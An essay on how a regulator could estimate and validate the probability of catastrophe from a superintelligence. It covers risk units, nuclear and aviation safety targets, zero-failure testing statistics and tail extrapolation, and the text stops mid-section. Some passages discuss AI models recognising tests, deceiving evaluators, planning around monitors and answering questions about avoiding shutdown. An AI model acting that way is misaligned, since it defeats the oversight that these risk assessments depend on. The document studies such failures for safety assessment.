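# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a superintelligence that has never been built

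## What the number means and how low it would have to be

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but people still estimate the probability that one would lead to catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects public guesses that range from under 0.01% to over 95%.

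Engineers in older industries routinely estimate the probability of accidents. In probabilistic risk assessment, which is used to produce safety figures for nuclear reactors, analysts trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each would occur and add up the results. They can draw on decades of experience with pumps, valves and operators. A superintelligence has no operating record, so it is unclear whether an estimate for one could be credible.

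Some proponents of a ban on superintelligence would lift it only if there were broad scientific agreement that the technology is safe. Suppose such a ban is in force, and a developer asks a regulator to lift it, estimating the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Before the regulator can judge whether the estimate is right, somebody has to work out what it means and whether one in a million would be low enough.

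### A probability without a track record

"Probability" can mean either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is how often an event occurs in repeated trials of the same kind, such as burst tyres per thousand landings. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person can hold one about an event that has never occurred. The developer's figure has to be a credence, because no superintelligence has been built and a frequency can't be calculated from zero trials.

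The choice between frequentist and Bayesian probability matters because they treat missing data in opposite ways. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a frequentist may give probability 0 to any harm that does not appear in the data, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and ends up above 0 even if nobody has observed the harm. A company that uses the frequentist approach does best by collecting as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when an applicant chooses whichever interpretation of probability suits it.

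A credence also mixes randomness with ignorance (aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, in the technical literature). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates them with the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. An observer who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. One who counts only the visible star would say 1/6, and one who counts every side that could have a star would say 4/6. Over thousands of rolls, the star would come up with a definite frequency of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on what is on the hidden sides. Looking at those sides would remove the ignorance, but each roll would still be random.

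Lohn uses "Belief" for the share of the evidence that supports an outcome (1/6 here) and "Plausibility" for the share that does not rule it out (4/6). He argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk. Researchers may find that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time in an experiment, but they still would not know when a future system would begin to deceive or how society would respond.

A developer who has found no sign of danger has shown that Belief in catastrophe is low, but has not lowered its Plausibility. To bring Plausibility down to one in a million, the developer would need positive evidence strong enough to rule out catastrophe almost entirely, and nobody can tell from a single number whether that evidence exists. Lohn describes two experts who both put the chance of extinction at 25%. One is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it will not. The other is 0.1% certain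 that it will, 0.3% certain that it will not, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. A regulator ought to treat these two estimates very differently, even though the ratio of certainty for to certainty against is the same in both.

### Five things to fix first

Even if one in a million is an honest credence, its meaning is unclear until the application specifies the event. Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show why this matters. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is close to certain.

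The paper then applies the point to the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. The chance that a given interaction with a system causes harm is usually low. The chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year can be far higher, because it accumulates over users and time. If the risk is one in a million per interaction and people interact with the system ten million times a year, the expected number of harms is about ten a year, and a year without any is very unlikely. Both probabilities describe the same system. Since the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to the companies themselves, and a lower risk class brings lighter duties, a company could save money by assessing the risk per interaction instead of per year.

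For a superintelligence, the application has to specify the harm, the system, the safeguards, the period and the unit for counting the risk.

The harm could be human extinction, the death of 10% of humanity, or a permanent loss of control over AI (some researchers call the probability of that last outcome the "Compton constant"). These can have very different probabilities, and "catastrophe" could mean any of them. In aviation the word covers an accident with two deaths. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem with the same number that appears in the application. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it had not defined a large release. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published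 in 2025, the staff tried for years to define it, concluded that only a simple qualitative statement was practical, and in 1993 got permission to stop.

A probability estimated for one model also does not apply to its successor, to a copy with new tools, or to a competitor's product. Lifting a ban would presumably allow more than one applicant to proceed, so the regulator needs the probability of catastrophe from everything the decision would permit.

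A risk estimate can most easily omit bad cases through its assumptions about safeguards. The NRC said it left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk, so no calculation against those goals covered an attack on a plant. Growiec and Prettner likewise analyze only AI takeover. They say including accidents and deliberate misuse would make the total risk higher. A developer's estimate of one in a million might assume that monitoring works, nobody steals the model and staff follow procedure, but the regulator needs an estimate based on how people would actually run the safeguards.

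The estimate has to cover a period long enough for the harm to occur. Growiec and Prettner distinguish extinction at the moment of takeover from extinction decades later, when an initially well-behaved system meets circumstances that its goals do not fit and resists correction. An estimate for the first year of operation would miss the second kind.

The remaining issue is the unit, meaning what the probability is "per". The table keeps the developer's number fixed and changes only the unit, for a world that runs 1,000 systems over 50 years. It treats each trial as independent.

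| "One in a million" means | Exposure | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| In total | Everything the permission leads to | 0.0001% |
| Per year | 50 years | 0.005% |
| Per system | 1,000 systems | 0.1% |
| Per system per year | 1,000 systems for 50 years | 4.9% |
| Per hour of operation | One system for 50 years | 35% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 300,000, a gap that could arise even if experts agreed about the technology.

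### How repeated risks add up

The table uses the formula (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives the chance of getting through *n* independent trials if each has probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of losing control, the chance of keeping control through 20 generations is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Through 69 generations, it is about 50%. If more capable generations are also more dangerous, and the risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each generation, the chance of keeping control through 20 generations drops to about 56%. A constant yearly risk, however small, makes the event certain eventually. Growiec and Prettner note that a hazard of *m* per year gives an expected lifespan of 1/*m* years.

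The 82% figure assumes that the risks are independent, and whether they are depends on where the 1% comes from. Suppose developers use one method of control for every generation, and the 1% is the chance that this method does not work at all. A flawed method would let the first generation get loose and a sound one would keep all 20 safe, so the chance of survival would be 99%, not 82%. Reality probably lies somewhere between these two cases, since later generations will share some methods with earlier ones and bring new problems of their own. An applicant has an obvious reason to prefer the single-method case, because it leaves fewer risks to multiply together, but would have to show that what made one generation safe will keep working for the next.

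### How low is low enough

Nuclear and aviation regulators have both written down tolerable levels, meaning the highest probabilities they would accept.

For reactors, the NRC uses a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, alongside the 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release. The core damage figure is a benchmark for judging regulations, not a licensing requirement. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at that benchmark would have about a 39% chance of at least one core damage accident in 50 years. A regulator can accept that risk because a damaged core may still stay inside its containment building, and because the country would survive and could learn from the accident.

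For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks that failure conditions be less likely the more harm they would cause. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits the average probability of each condition to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for major failures, 1 in 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 in a billion for catastrophic ones. Catastrophic failures would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

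The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from taking an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions. A machine that ran continuously at that combined accident rate would carry a risk of roughly 9 in 10,000 per year. A developer could therefore quote the aviation standard accurately and still propose a limit far looser than one in a million a year.

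Neither regulator had to consider a harm to everyone. One way to extend their levels is to hold expected deaths constant. If an airliner with 200 people aboard is allowed a given catastrophic failure once in a billion hours, the matching level for eight billion people is about 1 in 5 trillion per year. I doubt any evidence could support a number that low, but the calculation shows that the aviation figure is far from directly transferable.

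Some also argue that the acceptable probability should fall faster than the number of deaths rises. In 1980 the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed giving one accident with many early deaths more weight than the same deaths spread over many small accidents, using a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2. If that coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would count about 96 times as much as eight billion separate single deaths. The numerical objectives that the NRC adopted in 1986 cover the risk to people living near a plant and do not include this weighting.

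Growiec and Prettner give a more basic reason by comparing two groups of 1,000 people. In the first, each person faces an independent 1% chance of death. In the second, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies together. Expected deaths are ten in both groups, but the first will almost certainly survive as a group and can replace its losses through reproduction, while the second has a 1% chance of leaving nobody to do so. Gasiola and colleagues see a related weakness in multiplying probability by severity, since an extreme harm can be rated "minimal risk" if its probability is small enough. They interpret the AI Act to mean that severity should be considered first.

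### The economic case for accepting more

But if a superintelligence could make people vastly richer, or cure most diseases, then banning it would also harm people, and some risk would be worth taking. Growiec and Prettner try to calculate how much. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In the first, there is no transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans, and consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. In the second, there is transformative AI, with a probability *p* of immediate extinction, which counts as zero welfare. Otherwise, consumption grows at 30% a year. The planner is indifferent when *p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ, where *W*₀ is total discounted welfare without the AI and *W*ₐ is welfare with an AI that turns out well.

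With a 3% discount rate, the answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, the parameter that governs how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- At risk aversion 1, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare without limit, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of about 45%.
- At 1.5, their baseline, the limit is 0.28%.
- At 2, it is about 0.00115%, or 1 in 87,000.

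Below 1, the calculation can break down. At 0.7, with the same growth and discount rate, the good future has infinite value, so the planner would build the AI at any risk short of certainty.

The tolerable risk drops between 1 and 1.5 because any value above 1 puts a ceiling on welfare, and people in the model are already very close to it. In the baseline, total welfare is about 66.43 without the AI and 66.62 with it, against a maximum of 66.67, so there is very little left to gain. Faster growth barely raises the tolerable risk, which is still only 0.30% at 40% growth a year.

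I think the weakest part of the calculation is its assumption about how close people are to the ceiling. The model measures consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, but the published results imply a starting level of about 47,000, which looks more like yearly spending in dollars. With a starting level of 100 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%. The paper therefore shows that the answer is very sensitive to contestable inputs, but it does not give regulators 0.28% as a safety standard.

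It is also unclear whose risk aversion should count. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and think they may be much more willing to gamble than the public they decide for. They concede that AI might reduce other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, which would favour building it, but reply that it might equally increase them.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a continuing hazard that rises with consumption towards a fixed yearly maximum. With risk aversion of 2 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner accepts a maximum of no more than 0.36 in a million per year. The developer's figure of one in a million, which is acceptable as a one-off total, would therefore be too high as a yearly rate.

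### What validating the figure would take

Nuclear and aviation regulators do not rely on a calculated probability alone, even for machines they know well. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners held that the uncertainties were too large to use numerical risk objectives as licensing standards. NRC staff (1997) acknowledged that, in practice, the agency used its safety goals without stating how confident it was that a plant met them. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and it separately requires that no single failure be able to cause one.

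Validating the application's figure of one in a million would take evidence, independent of the developer, that it is close to the true probability of the event the regulator is being asked to permit. Outside experts would need access to the system and to the whole calculation, including the cases it leaves out. They would need reason to think that what they observed in weaker systems or under test conditions still holds for a superintelligence operating in the outside world. They would also need enough confidence in the reasoning that its chance of error did not far exceed the estimated risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that hides a real danger is a thousand times the developer's figure.

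## What tests without a failure can show

The most direct evidence the developer could offer is a long series of tests without a failure. Statisticians have a standard method for calculating how low a probability of failure such a series supports. The method assumes that every test has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and that no test affects another.

The chance that *n* such tests all pass is again (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which it reaches 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that 30,000 tests without a failure support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", and about 3 million support "below 1 in a million".

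A single failure in *n* tests raises the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With no failures, the 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. The backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 46,000 tests without a failure to support at 99% confidence. That backup was hardwired, while the primary system ran on software and had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

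Salako and Zhao explain that 95% confidence means a system worse than the bound would pass every test at most 5% of the time. This is a frequency, but the regulator needs a credence that this particular system is safe. Suppose nine in ten of the systems that reach the regulator fail on average once in a million tests, and the rest never fail. After 3 million tests each, all of the safe systems and about 5% of the others will have passed every test, so about 31% of the systems that passed are of the failing kind.

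A developer that can run thousands of copies of a model at once could run three million short tests without much difficulty. But these tests only bound the risk per test. At ten million uses a year, keeping the yearly risk below one in a million requires a risk per use below 1 in 10 trillion. Supporting that claim would take 30 trillion tests without a failure.

### The limits engineers found for software

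In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test programs that control aircraft and reactors. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

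Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly concluded that nobody could demonstrate that complex software met the aviation requirement of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not consider the requirement excessive, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

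*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The obstacle is the time a realistic test takes, and some systems can be tested quickly enough to avoid it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

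A superintelligence seems unlikely to fit this exception. Questions with checkable answers make quick tests, but the regulator wants to know whether the system would stay under control through, say, ten years of running companies and laboratories. Three million ten-year trials would take 30 million system-years. A simulation might shorten the trials, but someone would have to show that it was accurate.

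Developers usually repair the faults they find, and the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli projected this trend for a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

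### Testing the safeguards separately

Testing safeguards one at a time appears to reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 such attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance per task of an undetected attempt, and a few thousand tests of each part without a failure would be enough to support both rates.

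The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli discuss the same idea for aircraft, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence implies that two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment on the question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

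Testing can't easily rule out dependence between failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, joint failures would be 1,000 times as frequent as that calculation implies, yet 100 years of testing would probably show none. For a superintelligence, the dependence could be much stronger, because a system that planned something dangerous would also have a strong reason to plan around its monitor.

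Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, and found neither "very appealing": accepting a much weaker reliability requirement, or no longer trying to establish reliability by experiment.

### Even odds for the next thousand hours

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a period without failure. They assumed that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance about that rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is then

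*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, the odds of another thousand are even, and the chance of another ten thousand is 1 in 11. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion were even.

By the same formula, one clean year with a superintelligence would give about a 2% chance of 50 more. This shows how little one clean year contributes by itself. It isn't a forecast, because the formula assumes no other knowledge about the risk, and everyone has some. An observer who relied on the record alone would need about 50 million clean years to bring the estimated risk over the next 50 years down to one in a million.

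Any confidence beyond what a failure-free test supports has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants to claim that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

A developer's track record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a method of development has worked for all of the *n* systems that used it, and the observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works the next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer that had kept 20 generations of AI under control could claim a 21/22 chance of controlling the next one, which leaves about a 4.5% chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic,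 because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A superintelligence would differ from every earlier system in its level of intelligence, which is what makes it dangerous.

Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable, and their makers can prove it with data from many copies in service. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But the regulator has to decide whether to approve a product before its release, when this data doesn't exist yet.

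Harsher tests don't supply the missing evidence either. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the weight it will carry and infer that it will hold under normal traffic, because more weight is always worse. Software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, so there is no single stress that testers can increase in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs. The same caution applies to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke bad behaviour. A model that has resisted a thousand clever attacks could still behave badly in an ordinary situation that none of the attackers tried.

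### Assuming the worst

If so much depends on the prior belief, an assessor can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient prior. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000", and leaves the rest of the prior unspecified. Of all the complete priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

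Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use exactly this 75% belief in an example about safety software that acts only on demand. The assessor wants to know whether the software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. In the worst prior, the 75% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, which is as bad as the assessor's statement allows. The other 25% sits just above 1 in 10,000, because among all the systems that miss the target, those that barely miss it are the most likely to pass the tests. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence is

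0.75 × 0.99999^*n* / (0.75 × 0.99999^*n* + 0.25 × 0.9999^*n*).

That comes to 88% after 10,000 tests without a failure and 98% after 30,000. So far the method is conservative but workable, and more testing always helps.

Passing tests is weaker evidence of reliability if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao allow for the possibility that one pass makes another more likely. This could happen because the tests are all too easy, or because whoever checks the results overlooks failures. In the worst case, an unreliable system gets the same result on every test, so if it passes once, it passes every time. The table applies their formula with a 5% doubt that the tests are independent.

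| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.1% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% after roughly 36,000 tests and then falls sharply, although no test has failed. Even the good system in this worst case fails once in 100,000 demands, so it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. An unreliable system whose tests all give the same result has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. As the clean record grows, it therefore looks more and more like a sign that something is wrong with the testing.

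Even a very small doubt about whether the tests are independent can matter. In another of Salako and Zhao's calculations, the software has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt, that bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

This pessimism is partly built into the assumptions. Confidence collapses because the worst prior puts no probability on a system much better than 1 in 100,000. If the assessor can justify some confidence that the system has no faults, clean tests never lower confidence, though they may not raise it very far. With 70% confidence in a faultless system and the same 5% doubt about the tests, confidence levels off at 93%.

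Salako and Zhao consider this belief reasonable for a reactor protection system that is simple enough to be perfect, but not for driverless cars, which rely on machine learning. A superintelligence would need to be free only of faults that lead to catastrophe. Its assessor would still need a good reason for the 70%, and 93% confidence is far too low to support a figure of one in a million.

A few failures could help build confidence, because a mixture of passes and failures shows that the tests do not all have the same outcome. Salako and Zhao find that confidence can then approach certainty after enough further successes. But a regulator can't hope for such failures when each one would be a catastrophe.

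*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to estimate how likely a system is to handle its next *m* demands without failing. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. An assessor who specifies only three probabilities from that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest of it, may need 46,861.

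This tenfold increase comes only from caution about the prior, since the calculation still treats the demands as independent. Salako and Muhammad also find that, for some priors, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

### What changes with a superintelligence

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from results in a different one. To draw a fair sample of tests for a superintelligence, testers would have to know which situations it will meet and how often. Many of those situations would arise only because superintelligences were already at work, designing new technologies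 or dealing with each other, so existing data could not include them.

The system must also stay the same, since tests without a failure on one version do not carry over to the next. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. A developer that updated its model every month would therefore have to run its 3 million tests every month. Freezing the model would avoid this but would also leave known flaws in place.

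Tests are also uninformative if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that current models can sometimes tell a test from real use. A system that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would be the extreme case of what Salako and Zhao call dependent results. It would pass any number of tests, whatever it did afterwards. Badly chosen tests can produce such a series with ordinary software, but a superintelligence might produce one on purpose. The right-hand column of the table applies to a regulator who gives that possibility a probability of 5%, and there the millionth clean test weakens the case that the system is safe.

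Even a system with no intention to deceive might be unable to fail in the laboratory. If it has no connection to the outside world, it can't seize control of anything there, so a thousand years in isolation without a failure would provide almost no evidence about the risk after release. Testers can stage an opportunity, for instance by leaving what looks like an unguarded way out of the test environment, but the staging would have to fool a superintelligence.

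The alternative is to test the system in the real world, where it could do real harm. But 3 million trials without a failure support a risk "below 1 in a million" per trial only because a system with a risk of 1 in a million would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many trials. Testers of aircraft software can run the program on the ground, record a failure and continue. With a superintelligence, the failure would be the catastrophe itself, and there might be nobody left to continue the trials. If the catastrophe is extinction, anyone alive to read the record will see no failures, whether the risk was high or low. Testers can safely observe only lesser failures, and the developer would have to argue from those to the risk of catastrophe.

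## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Insurers often have to price losses larger than any on record. They fit a curve to how often smaller losses of each size occur and extend it to the size they are worried about. A developer could try the same with AI, where small failures are plentiful. If it worked, the developer could estimate the probability of a catastrophe without causing one, and without running the 3 million tests that the rule of three requires for a claim of one in a million.

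### Reading off the tail

The method uses extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution (the part that holds rare, extreme outcomes) resembles one of three shapes. It may end at a maximum, fall off roughly exponentially, or follow a power law. Hydrologists and seismologists can therefore estimate the chance of an extreme flood or earthquake from the largest events in their records, without modelling the ordinary ones. They must still judge from the data which shape applies and where the tail begins.

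Under a power law, very large losses stay more likely than under the other two shapes:

P(loss above *x*) ∝ *x*^−*a*

The exponent *a* sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If *a* is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If *a* is 1.5, it is about 1/32 as likely.

Suppose AI incidents that cost over $100 million happen about once a year, and the frequency of incidents above a given cost follows a power law with exponent *a*. A threshold of $1 trillion is 10,000 times higher, so the yearly chance of an incident above it is about 10^(−4*a*). That is 1 in 10,000 if *a* is 1, and 1 in a million if *a* is 1.5. The developer's claim of one in a million would be right if *a* is 1.5, but a hundred times too low if *a* is 1.

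A small sample may not be enough to distinguish the two exponents. The usual estimate of *a* from *n* losses has a standard error of about *a*/√*n*. With 20 incidents and an estimate of 1.25, the 95% range for *a* is 0.7 to 1.8, so the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss could be anywhere from 1 in 630 to 1 in 16 million. Even with 100 incidents, the range for *a* would be 1.0 to 1.5. These figures also depend on the tail being a power law.

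### An estimate for 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the method to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been, based on all the smaller ones. Their database listed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people according to the database. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq in 2007 that killed about 500 people.

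They then fitted curves to the attacks that had killed at least ten people. To account for chance variation in which attacks occurred, they refitted the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The power law had an exponent of about 1.4 in the formula above (Clauset and Woodard give it as 2.4, because they define it for the density). It implies that each deadly attack had roughly a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives about a 30% chance of at least one attack that deadly.

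Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted about equally well, and a statistical test could not separate the three.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, tail starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |

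These estimates differ by a factor of three, even though the curves extend to only 5.5 times the size of the largest attack left in the data. They would differ more for larger attacks, because the log-normal and the stretched exponential eventually fall faster than any power law. The choice of data also affects the estimate, which rose to 56% when Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate power law for each type of weapon and combined the results.

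The spread in the models' estimates didn't matter for their purpose. They wanted to know whether the attack was a statistical outlier, which they took to mean a probability below about 1%, and every model's estimate was much higher. A regulator comparing an estimate with a fixed limit would need to know which curve was right.

Predicting future attacks was even harder because nobody knew how many there would be. Clauset and Woodard forecast the probability of at least one attack on that scale from 2012 to 2021. Their estimates ranged from 4%, assuming a log-normal distribution and 400 deadly attacks a year, to 94%, assuming a power law and 10,000 a year.

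All of these figures depend on the assumption that small and large attacks come from the same unchanging process. Clauset and Woodard thought it would be foolish to assume this in a very strong sense, but found it justified for the whole world over several decades. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), they called the regularity of the data a puzzle, because each attack depends on so many chance circumstances. A curve can be useful before anyone has explained it, but until then it is hard to know how far it can safely be extended.

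### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

With language models, developers can measure how close each test came to a failure. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try might get a dangerous one on the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The paper reports that the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries rises predictably with *n*. Each time *n* grows tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor.

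Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets instructions for making a poison once in 10^6 answers, and the worst of 1,000 gets them once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would therefore succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

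Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a nearly straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

They tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores gave too low a forecast in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

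But some of the misses must have been very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method did much better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, with an average error of about 15%. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions might not reflect what it would do in more open-ended situations. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but have not checked. They also kept the model and the source of the queries the same throughout.

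An earlier project at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, tackled a simpler version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a tiny model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) in response to random text. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4 billion samples, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000.

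One kind of method, importance sampling, favours inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for this bias. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the output's probability from the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it might work when nobody can find such inputs.

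In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) showed that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that triggered them and returned an estimate of zero. The main alternative tended to overestimate the probability, which they suggest may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risk. Their models were very small, with one to four layers.

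### Making the failure common first

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses larger models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On a single try, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

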